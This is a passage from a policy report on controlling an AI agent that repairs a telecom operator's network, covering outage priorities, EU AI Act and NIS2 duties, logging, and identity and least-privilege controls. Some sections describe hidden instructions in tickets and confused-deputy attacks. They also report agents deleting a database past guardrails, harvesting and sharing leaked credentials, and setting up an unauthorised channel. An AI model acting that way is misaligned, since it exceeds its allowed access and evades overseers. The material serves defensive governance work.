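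Tighter limits on the agent strengthen the argument. If the agent cannot restart DNS servers, its worst mistake might be to cut off the same 4,000 households for three hours. It would then do better overall even if it made that mistake in a quarter of its repairs. An operator that wants an agent's speed therefore has a reason to limit the damage it can do, and showing that the possible damage is small takes far less testing than showing that errors are rare.

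The argument has two weaknesses, though neither defeats it. First, it compares the agent with one tired engineer, but a simple program would have been enough at Optus. By arrangement with the emergency service, the program could have placed a test call after every network change and raised an alarm if the call failed, without any power to change a router. Second, the calculation treats all lost hours as equal. It counts an hour without television and an hour without emergency calls as one customer-hour each, so an agent that follows this measure will make choices that few people would defend.

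### Which district comes back first?

Suppose an equipment failure cuts off four areas and the agent can restore only one at a time. The software firm has set it to restore the most customers per minute of work.

| Area | Customers | Repair time | Customers per minute | Back after (simple rule) | Back after (with time limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 12,000 | 20 min | 600 | 20 min | 20 min |
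| Suburb | 9,000 | 30 min | 300 | 50 min | 75 min |
| Hospital quarter | 1,500 | 15 min | 100 | 65 min | 45 min |
| Rural valley | 800 | 40 min | 20 | 105 min | 30 min for emergency calls, 105 min for everything |

The simple rule works well for its intended purpose, minimizing the total wait. If the town centre goes first, 9,000 people in the suburb wait an extra 20 minutes, or 180,000 customer-minutes. If the suburb goes first, 12,000 people in the town centre wait an extra 30 minutes, or 360,000 customer-minutes. The same comparison holds for every adjacent pair in the queue, so ranking by customers per minute always gives the smallest total wait. With this ranking, the average customer here waits 37 minutes.

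The hospital is listed as one customer on the network map, so it waits over an hour behind 21,000 other customers. The valley waits longest because few people live there and its lines are long, and for the same reasons it will come last after the next outage too. People in the town centre, the suburb and the hospital quarter can still call an ambulance on the mobile network, but the valley has lost both fixed and mobile service.

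A time limit for restoring the hospital is safer than counting it as several thousand customers, because no number of other customers can outweigh a time limit. The extra weight helps in the example, but a large enough suburb would still push the hospital back. The operator could require that every area can make emergency calls within 30 minutes and that the hospital is back within 45 minutes. The hospital's limit must be shorter than the time its backup phones can last. Within these limits, the agent still ranks areas by customers per minute.

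The agent again restores the town centre first. It then spends 10 minutes routing the valley's emergency calls over a slow backup link, restores the hospital quarter and the suburb, and finishes restoring the valley. The average wait rises to 46 minutes. Only the suburb waits longer, by 25 minutes. Its residents could fairly ask why, and the operator can answer that they were able to call for help throughout, while people in the valley were not.

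Some area has to get its broadband back last, and it is still the valley. If the yearly record shows that the valley is always last, a better restoration order will not solve the problem, and the operator may need to build a second link.

People outside the company should help set the limits. The hospital knows how long its backup phones last, and local councils may know of care homes that appear on the network map as ordinary households. A short conventional program can then sort the queue and reject any order that breaks the limits. The agent can still estimate repair times, which takes judgement, but its interpretation of the word "important" does not determine whether a hospital or a shopping street comes first.

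### Where the law asks for less

Emergency dispatch involves a similar choice. According to Recital 58 of the EU AI Act, systems that set priorities for sending out police, firefighters or medical aid should count as high-risk because they make decisions in situations that are very critical for people's life and health. The recital does not mention systems that decide who can phone for an ambulance.

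Two provisions of the Act could have covered this gap, but both exclude the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical digital infrastructure. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on such a system's output.

The 2026 amendments did not change the exceptions in Articles 27 and 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote only two paragraphs of Article 27, one on overlap with data protection assessments and one on a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop. The exception in the current text of *Article 27* matches the older copy in the European Commission's *Article 27* word for word. The European Commission's *Article 86*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, also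 retains its exception.

Neither article gives a reason for the exception, but it was not a late concession to national governments. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the European Parliament's draft already exempted systems that manage critical infrastructure but covered every other system on the high-risk list, and pressure from the other institutions then narrowed the duty much further.

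The most likely explanation is that legislators saw these systems as a matter of physical safety, which other parts of the Act cover, rather than as systems that judge individuals. That is a fair reason for the exception in Article 86, since a change to a router is seldom a decision about a named person. It is a weaker reason for the exception in Article 27, because the assessment identifies which groups of people a system is likely to affect and what harm they risk, which is well suited to network outages.

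Deleting the exception might not be enough, because Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice as examples of such services, and a private telecom company could argue that it provides none of them.

The amendments also make it less certain that the repair agent is high-risk. A system used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Articles 27 and 86 would not help the regional operator's customers in either case, because point 2 does not make the agent high-risk if it is not a safety component, and the agent falls under the exception if it is one. In the second case, most other duties for Annex III systems would bind the companies,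 but only from 2 December 2027, according to the online summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects to gaps in the right to an explanation and argues that people must always be able to get a meaningful one for AI decisions that affect them individually. Even that right may not help the valley, because the agent ranks areas and does not make decisions about individual residents. The EU's data protection law has the same limit. Its rules on automated decisions take precedence over Article 86, as the research programme AlgoSoc points out, but they only cover decisions about a particular person.

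Customers can complain to a national market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains, but they need grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. An operator can leave one valley's customers until last without breaking it.

An operator that accepts the five duties can fill in the Article 27 assessment voluntarily. The assessment covers the people likely to be affected, the harm they risk, how staff will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it handles complaints. But it does not cover whether a safer alternative exists, and the organisation must send the results to an authority without having to tell the people affected. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) proposes a fuller version for organisations that depend on large AI suppliers. It adds alternatives and ways to leave the supplier,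 requires an update after a material change of model or provider, and gives affected communities enough information to test whether the safeguards work. The regional operator could publish such an assessment without giving attackers much help, if it leaves out router names and account details.

### Full logs and private communications

The duty to explain failures can also conflict with the duty to protect customers' privacy. To explain why the agent moved a town's traffic, an investigator needs the text that the model received before it issued the command, but the agent's tools currently log only the command. The operator therefore has a reason to keep everything. But the model's input includes customers' complaints and attachments, as well as log entries that may show who was online and when. After a year, the operator would hold a searchable archive of its customers' problems. The Australian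 Signals Directorate guidance warns that agentic systems become attractive targets because they gather so much sensitive information in one place.

Logs kept under the AI Act must still comply with EU privacy law. The Act's amended Article 2 states that EU law on data protection, privacy and the confidentiality of communications applies to personal data processed under the Act. It also leaves intact the 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. An operator therefore cannot justify keeping a permanent record of its customers' messages by calling it an AI log.

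The operator can resolve most of the conflict by treating each kind of information separately. Commands, device readings, model versions and approvals reveal little about customers, so the operator can keep them in full. A repair agent does not need the content of calls or messages, since error counters show whether a link is failing, so its tools should never pass that content on. Ticket text is harder to handle. Instead of a copy, the permanent log can hold the ticket's number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. An investigator can then find the ticket and prove that it is the version the model received, and the ticket system can still delete the text on its usual schedule.

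A ticket may still disappear before anyone suspects a problem. To cover this, the operator can keep an encrypted copy of the full input and delete it automatically after a fixed period. Two people from different departments would have to open it together, and only after an outage or a complaint. They would keep the relevant hours and let the rest expire. The period has to be longer than the time customers have to complain. If customers have six weeks and the copy lasts only four, the operator cannot answer a customer who complains in the fifth week, even though that customer has a right to an answer.

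The operator loses some ability to investigate when the encrypted copy expires, because a hidden instruction that reached the agent's notes could take effect later. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping every version of the notes and by blocking the agent from copying customers' words into them. Removing the risk entirely would require keeping everyone's tickets indefinitely, and customers who cannot leave the network should not have to accept that for a better investigation.

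## Which security laws and standards already apply to an agent?

Most of the security duties the regional operator had before it bought the repair agent also cover the agent's work. These duties apply to a company or to a product on sale, so they cover a route change whether an engineer, a script or an agent makes it. They differ mainly in how they are enforced. A regulator can fine the operator for breaching some of them, while others are binding only if a customer writes them into a contract.

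In the table, NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ISO/IEC 27001 comes from the two main international standards bodies, and ETSI is a European telecom standards body.

| Instrument | Force | Bearing on the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 21 | Binding through each EU country's own law | Covers the systems that the company uses to deliver its services |
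| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Binding directly in the EU | Covers the cloud and data-centre business but not the telecom network |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on manufacturers, in full from 11 December 2027 | Covers the software firm if it sells the agent as a product to install |
| AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Depends on whether the agent is a "safety component" |
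| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies, and on others by contract | Would matter to an American operator that sells cloud services to the government |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Helps a company organise its security work |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary, though customers often demand it | Covers the agent if the company includes it in the certified scope |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Sets baseline security for AI systems, including agents |

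### What binds the operator in the EU

NIS2 is the EU's 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems. Article 21 requires companies in listed sectors to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems they use, in ten areas including incident handling, backups, cryptography and staff training. The regional operator is an "essential entity", the more strictly supervised class, because its government has designated it as critical. Member states must set the maximum fine for such companies at no less than 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

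Article 21 does not mention agents, but several of its areas fit the repair agent well. Business continuity requires the operator to have a tested way to recover from an agent's mistake. Access control covers the agent's service account. Supply chain security is a looser fit because the directive concentrates on a company's direct suppliers. The software firm is a direct supplier, but the AI laboratory supplies the software firm and may have no contract with the operator. The laboratory can still affect repairs by changing or withdrawing the model. A government can also cut off access to a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An operator whose agent ran on that model would have needed a replacement immediately.

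Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out detailed requirements under Article 21 for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, DNS providers and content delivery networks. It does not cover public telecom networks. The regional operator's cloud business must therefore follow the regulation, while its broadband and mobile business follows the requirements of national law and the national regulator. A single edge router may carry traffic for both, so it would be simpler to apply the stricter procedure everywhere.

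The regulation's rules on change management matter most for a repair agent. They cover emergency changes and changes to configuration, such as a new route preference. The company must document each change and, depending on the risk, test it and assess its possible impact beforehand. If an emergency prevents the company from following the normal procedure, it must record the result of the change and explain why.

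An agent that composes its repairs during a fault could end up using the emergency exception for everything, and at 20 changes a night the exception would become the normal procedure. The operator can avoid this by testing and assessing a type of change in advance, for example moving a town's traffic to a second link that has at least 40 percent spare capacity. The agent may then make that change whenever the conditions hold, and any other change counts as an emergency that needs an explanation. The operator could not write that explanation from the present logs, because they leave out the model's input.

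The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to the makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. They must design products securely, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones during a support period. If the software firm sells the agent as a program that customers install, these duties fall on the firm. The agent may also belong to a stricter class, because the Act lists network management systems among its "important" products. It is less clear whether the Act covers the hosted model. The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed or had designed under its responsibility, which hardly describes a general model that a laboratory sells to thousands of firms.

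Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act can also apply when an agent writes code that ends up in a connected product. This does not affect the regional operator's agent, which changes only the operator's own network. It would affect a router manufacturer that used an agent to write its routers' software.

### Is the repair agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the provider is the first to judge whether its own product is one. The repair agent meets the first condition in the Commission's draft guidelines because a designated critical entity uses it.

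The agent must also be a "safety component". The Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 describes components that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to run. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and the fire-alarm controls of cloud computing centres. The 2026 exception for efficiency and automation tools does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

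The repair agent's goal of restoring service with as little downtime as possible is an efficiency goal, so its classification depends on what happens when it fails. If the agent sends a wrong command, it could cut a working link to the emergency call centre. The Optus outage showed that this danger is real. The software firm could argue that a failure is harmless because the duty engineer would repair faults as she did before the company bought the agent, but that is true only if the agent simply stops working.

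The firm could also argue that the harm is too indirect. A closed router port injures nobody by itself, and a pumping station that loses its link may run safely on its last settings for hours. This argument works for the pumping station if its controllers behave that way, which the firm may not know. It is weak for emergency calls, because a caller cannot wait for hours. The agent as the operator uses it is probably a safety component, mainly because of the emergency calls.

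Small changes to the purpose lead to different answers.

| Purpose of the agent | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise tickets and suggest repairs to the engineer | Probably not | It has no safety function, and a person decides on every action |
| Restart only the customer login service | Probably not | A failure keeps customers out of their accounts but endangers nobody |
| Restore service on all 300 edge routers | Probably yes | A wrong command can cut off emergency calls |
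| Do the same, and keep the cooling controllers within safe limits | Yes | It now protects equipment and people directly |
| Detect and block hostile traffic, and do nothing else | No, according to Recital 55 | The recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity |

The exclusion in the last row is awkward because a security agent that blocks the wrong addresses can cut off a hospital as thoroughly as a repair agent can. The recital excludes the security agent because of its purpose. A recital cannot override the Act's articles, so a court could still consider what happens when such an agent fails. But a provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk class would have a reason to call its product a security tool.

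An Annex III system is also exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person then makes. The agent that only suggests repairs could rely on this exemption, but an agent that reroutes a town's traffic on its own could not plausibly do so.

An agent's classification depends on the purpose stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose the software firm's manual forbids use on any router that carries emergency calls or industrial links. The firm can then reasonably classify the agent as not high-risk. Later, an engineer at the regional operator adds a line to the agent's instructions, telling it to keep the cooling controllers running within safe limits whatever else fails. That line gives the agent a safety function. Under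 Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The regional operator would then have to meet requirements for a product it did not build, possibly without its legal department knowing about the edit. It should therefore treat the agent's written goal as a controlled document, as it would a firewall policy.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must set up a risk management process, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep automatic logs, allow human oversight, and have adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the repair agent is not high-risk, the Act imposes few requirements on it, but Article 21 of NIS2 applies to the operator in both cases.

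The AI laboratory that provides the model has its own duties, whatever the class of the agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations counts as posing "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties. The extra duties concern the model's risks in general, not its use on a particular network.

### The AI Act's postponed dates

Under the original Act, duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by separate EU safety law, such as lifts, it moved the date by a year to 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the repair agent if it is high-risk. The later date could matter to the same company if it bought a machine with a built-in AI safety component.

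The Act's transitional rule exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before these duties start, until someone significantly changes their design. The regional operator could therefore keep using its present agent after December 2027 without meeting the duties. The exemption may be short in practice, because providers often replace models and a new model could count as a significant design change. The rule also gives the operator a bad incentive to keep an old model.

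The Commission's classification guidelines should have removed some of the doubt about safety components. The Act originally required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft in June. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, had published no guidance on agents, and that its help desk called its considerations on the subject "only preliminary".

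The standards that would translate the Act into engineering requirements were also late. The two European standards bodies responsible aimed to finish them by the end of 2026 and planned to publish the most delayed drafts straight after a positive vote. Three drafts matter for a repair agent: one on risk management, one on logging and human oversight, and one on cybersecurity, which is relevant to where an agent's permission checks should sit. Nannini and colleagues note that the main public classifications of attacks on agents appeared after the cybersecurity standard's drafting cycle and had not been incorporated into its working text. The Future Society, a policy organisation they cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

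### What binds in the United States, and what is optional

The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2. Grid companies must follow the electricity industry's NERC CIP standards, and pipeline companies have had to follow security directives from the Transportation Security Administration. Telecom companies have fewer such obligations. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an older wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

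NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls in 20 families, is mandatory for some organisations and voluntary for others. Federal agencies must select and apply controls from it, and so must cloud companies that sell to them, under the government's cloud authorisation programme, FedRAMP. An American equivalent of the regional operator would therefore have to apply the controls to servers that a federal office rents, but not to routers that serve a nearby town. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which NIST published in 2024, is shorter and does not by itself bind private companies. It groups security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

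Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, left this division in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order instructed federal agencies to strengthen their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, and extend cyber tools and services to critical infrastructure. It also set a deadline of 1 August for a classified process to test the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order identifies no new funding for these measures.

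National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the order rules out mandatory licensing of models. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, including using agents to access data illegally. An American operator might therefore get help and earlier access to new models, but would have no new duty concerning its repair agent.

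Rules for US federal agencies are sometimes recommended to private companies. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that by November 2026, agencies had to fix certain particularly dangerous vulnerabilities within three days. At the end of that month, CISA pointed organisations in general to its directive on prioritising security updates by risk, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA can enforce such directives only against civilian federal agencies.

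An order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated reason is that today's most advanced systems go well beyond what the older term originally described. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that older rules keep their wording. A compliance officer who searches only for "AI" may therefore miss newer guidance.

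### Standards that a company can choose

ISO/IEC 27001 describes how an organisation should manage information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks there, and compares its safeguards with a list of 93 controls. It must then justify, in a statement of applicability, which controls it uses and which it leaves out. The standard is easy to extend to an agent, since a new risk calls for a new assessment, but the result depends on which risks the organisation identifies. If nobody writes down that a customer's ticket could steer the agent, the assessment may contain no safeguard against it.

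ISO/IEC 27001 has an indirect legal role in Europe because the requirements of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 are based partly on it. A certified cloud company will therefore recognise most of the requirements, but its certificate does not create a legal presumption that it complies with the regulation.

ETSI EN 304 223 is specifically for AI systems. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of a model and its data. One requirement closely relevant to the repair agent is that when an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions there should go no further than its function needs, and someone should assess the risk of granting them. The account that covers all 300 edge routers would be hard to defend under this requirement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a blog post that New Business reprinted, names this standard as the baseline for AI systems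 "writ large, including agentic systems". It is a European standard but is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Can old frameworks cover a new kind of user?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. The directorate's guidance explains that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" that run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same attacks as other IT systems. Companies can therefore apply methods that already work, such as layered defences, access management, monitoring and incident response. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) reports that practitioners also asked the institute to build on existing frameworks and identify what is new.

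National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) takes the opposite view. It reads NIST's requests for comment as a sign that agents raise security, identity and governance problems that existing frameworks "weren't built to handle". It argues that rules in healthcare, finance and education assume human decision-makers. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars make a related criticism of the AI Act, which they find assumes distinct products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved.

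The texts partly support both sides. SP 800-53 limits access for users "or processes acting on behalf of users", so its drafters did consider software. But it is unclear on whose behalf the repair agent acts when an alarm, rather than a person, starts it. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires a company to link each user's identity to a single person and, separately, to keep oversight of the identities of its systems. The repair agent has a system's identity but makes the kind of decisions the company used to leave to a person. For identity controls, the question is how far an account can contain such an agent. Other controls also rest on assumptions that hold for an agent to different degrees.

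| Existing control | Assumption behind it | What happens with the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and rehearsed recovery | Something will fail, whatever the cause | The control works unchanged |
| Separate network zones | A fault or intruder should reach only one zone | The control works if the agent's account also stops at the boundary |
| Testing a change before release | The change exists before anyone needs it | The operator can test types of change but not every change |
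| Review of suppliers | The product stays the same between releases | The laboratory may change the model between reviews |
| Security training | The user learns the rules and remembers them | The operator can train the duty engineer, but a course does nothing for the agent |
| A manager's approval | The person asking can recognise a real answer | The agent may mistake an automatic reply for approval, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's tests |

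The accidents mostly support the agencies' position. PocketOS lost its database because a token gave too much access and a deletion took effect immediately, and companies knew how to prevent both long before there were agents. A separate rulebook for AI could also put the agent under one team and the routers under another, although the two have to work together on every repair.

The criticism is strongest for controls that depend on how the user behaves rather than on what the user can reach. The agencies concede in their guidance that mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. Article 21 still obliges the operator to manage the risk in those cases, and an unsuitable control is no defence. But an operator could meet every item on an old checklist without addressing the agent's particular weaknesses, and an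 auditor using the same checklist might not notice.

CISA's November alert extends the agencies' argument to attackers who use agents. CISA maintains that these tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques, and so recommends familiar defences such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, tightening access and separating networks. But the old frameworks also include controls that rely on someone reading a log the next morning, and these are of little use against an attacker, or a repair agent, that finishes within minutes.

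### How far NIST has got with agents

NIST is trying to adapt existing frameworks instead of replacing them. Its work on agents consists of several projects at different stages, which are often less finished than their names suggest.

| Work | Last confirmed stage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched 17 February 2026; comment periods ended on 9 March and 2 April | A programme of work, not a standard |
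| SP 800-53 overlays for single and multiple agents (COSAiS) | Among NIST's listed projects in January 2026 | In preparation |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft under discussion in January 2026 | Draft |
| Ten practices for incidents with rogue agents, with CISA and the National Security Agency | Published October 2026 | Finished and voluntary |

The AI Agent Standards Initiative has three priorities, according to the National Law Review: industry-led standards and American influence in international bodies, open protocols that let agents and other systems work together, and research on the security and identity of agents. Its first publications were a request for information and a concept paper. The request covered threats to agents, ways to measure their security, and the "promise of and possible gaps in" existing cybersecurity approaches, so NIST had not settled the dispute over old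 frameworks. The concept paper dealt with how agents should prove their identity and receive permissions. NIST also planned sessions in April on barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education, but not in telecoms or cloud services.

The article predicts that voluntary guidance will become obligatory as courts, regulators and customers come to treat it as the normal standard of care. It cites the precedent of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which appeared in executive orders, state laws and procurement rules within 18 months. Guidance can become binding this way, and an operator may first encounter the agent guidance in a customer's contract. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because President Trump rescinded the main executive order on AI from that period less than 15 months after President Biden signed it in October 2023.

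NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) is the project most likely to help an engineer. The SP 800-53 catalogue is too general to mention an agent's notes or a ticket that contains hidden instructions. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adds detail and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. For the repair agent, an overlay could specify that the router tool checks permissions at every command, not only when the agent starts. NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. The regional operator would need the single-agent overlay now, and the other if it ever divided the work among several agents.

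The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's January roadmap planned a public draft, another workshop and possibly a second draft between the preliminary text and the final version. The profile is meant to help a security chief set priorities, so an overlay will probably give more specific guidance on what a router should block.

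The ten incident practices in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) are further along. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, so they help most once an agent has gone wrong. An operator that uses SP 800-53 can write its own overlay for the permissions that determine how much damage an agent can do before then, while NIST works on the official one. The regional operator could start with the six tools in its agent's list and record for each which control applies, what limit it sets and who last tested it.

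## Can identity and access rules contain an agent?

Access rules can limit which routers the repair agent reaches, for how long and with which commands. They do much less to prevent a bad choice among the commands it is still allowed to use. Five established controls apply, four from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and one from SP 800-207, its guidance on zero trust, which gives no account or device access merely because it is already inside the network. The regional operator falls short on most of them, because all six of the agent's tools run under one account whose key never expires.

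### An identity of its own

Control IA-9 requires services and applications to identify themselves uniquely and prove their identity before they communicate with other systems. The repair agent has its own service account, so the operator seems to comply, but the agent's only proof of identity is a static key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that holds it can use it.

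The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. In practice, the machine that runs the agent holds a private key that never leaves it. Before each job, a separate service checks that the machine is running the expected software, then issues a certificate that expires within the hour. A thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the private key. The agencies also want operators to keep a register of their agents and refuse any identity not on it.

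The operator must also decide whose authority the agent uses. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes work an agent does for the business from work it does for one person. The repair agent does both. When an alarm starts it, it works for the company under its own identity. When an engineer asks it to fix a router, the request should carry her identity too, and the agent should do only what both she and it are allowed to do, so a trainee who can only read router settings cannot get the agent to change them. Thakker rules out lending the agent an engineer's login, because nobody could then tell their actions apart.

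A unique identity shows which agent sent a command, but not what led to it or whether the agent has changed since the operator tested it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its permissions stay the same. This would happen if the AI laboratory replaced the model behind the repair agent. The operator could include the model version in the agent's identity and block each new version from changing routers until someone has tested it, but this works only if the laboratory announces its changes.

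### Least privilege

Control AC-6, least privilege, allows only the access that an assigned task needs. This is easy to apply to a script, because its author knows what it will do. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but do not answer the question.

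A small conventional program can limit the repair agent's access by reading each alarm, looking up the router on the network map, and giving the agent write access to that router and the one at the far end of the failing link for 30 minutes. The program needs only the location of the repair, not its details. If the agent makes 20 repairs a night, it has 20 router-hours of write access a day, compared with 7,200 under the present account, which covers 300 routers around the clock. A thief or someone using a hidden instruction would have one 360th of the present opportunity to misuse that access.

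Some repairs would fail as a result, because a fault at one router can raise an alarm at another. The agent would then have access to the wrong pair and have to ask the duty engineer for more access. The operator can estimate how often this would happen by running last year's faults through the program. If the true fault lay outside the pair one time in twenty, the engineer would get about one extra call a night.

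The system that receives an agent's commands should enforce the agent's limits. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, PocketOS's chief executive said the agent got past its guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Even with that setting, the cloud host would have refused the command if the agent's token had not allowed deletions.

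NIST warns that even strict limits may not hold, because agents can exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that still work. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents found such credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared them with one another. The repair agent reads every ticket, so an engineer who pastes a password into a ticket gives the agent that password. Least privilege therefore also requires the operator to remove passwords from everything the agent reads.

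### Separation of duties

Control AC-5 divides a sensitive process among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, someone who writes a firewall change does not also approve it. For an agent, Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The agent may write the change and run a trial, but the change goes through the same review as an engineer's before it is applied. The agencies add that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

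They also suggest dividing the work among agents with fixed roles and having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. A second agent is a weaker check than a second person if both agents run on the same model and read the same text. For example, if a hidden instruction misleads each agent in 10% of attempts and their errors are independent, both fail in 1% of attempts. If the second agent instead fails in 80% of the cases where the first one does, both fail in 8% of attempts. A conventional program that compares the proposed change with the traffic counters is a better second check because it doesn't read tickets, where an instruction could be hidden.

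Separation of duties works among people partly because a colleague who joins in a fraud risks her job, but two agents with the same instructions have no comparable reason to disagree.

### Boundary protection

Control SC-7 requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the outer edge of a system and at key points inside it. The operator can put the agent on its own network segment, behind a gateway that lets it reach only its six tools and the laboratory's model. The agencies also recommend isolating agents in enclaves where the agents cannot write to the logs.

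The connection to the laboratory is a permanent opening in this boundary. The gateway can restrict it to one address and remove phone numbers from the text, but it cannot determine whether a particular sentence about a customer should leave the company.

Agents that are meant to work in isolation can also find ways to communicate. About 1,200 such agents set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 of them took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. If the regional operator ran several agents, they could exchange text through ticket notes, which all of them could read and write. A gateway that checks only addresses would not distinguish these messages from ordinary ticket work.

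A network company has an additional problem, because its agent's commands change the network that the boundary depends on. Suppose traffic to a pumping station normally passes through a filter on the main link, but the backup link has no filter. If the agent moves the traffic to the backup link, the pumping station loses that protection even though nobody has changed a firewall rule. The operator has to put an equivalent filter on every backup route before letting the agent use that route.

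### A decision for every request

Under zero trust, a separate policy service decides whether to allow each request, and an enforcement point in front of the resource carries out the decision. The agencies give an example of what can happen when each request is not checked. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information, and gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

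The repair agent's policy service would receive the agent's identity, the job number, the router and the command. It would check that the alarm is still active, that the router belongs to the job and that the second link has at least 40 percent spare capacity. The service should be ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same facts. It uses no language model and receives no ticket text, so persuasive wording does not affect its decisions.

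A series of requests can do harm even if each one passes these checks. For example, ten moves of 4,000 customers each could overload a link that has room for only two. The policy service therefore has to count the customers the agent moves and enforce a limit, such as 10,000 an hour.

The policy service also depends on the network that the agent repairs, so some routers may be unable to reach it in a major outage. If those routers accept commands anyway, the policy service no longer limits the agent, but if they refuse, the agent cannot help when the fault is at its worst. It is safer to refuse the agent and give the duty engineer an emergency login that works without the policy service. The operator then still needs enough engineers on call for its largest outages, however well the agent handles small ones.

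### The confused deputy

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the purchasing agent is a confused deputy because it uses its own rights on behalf of an attacker who lacks them. The finance system correctly confirms that the agent may approve payments, but nobody checks whether the person behind the request may do so. Other agents rely on the purchasing agent's output, so the fraud can spread before anyone suspects it.

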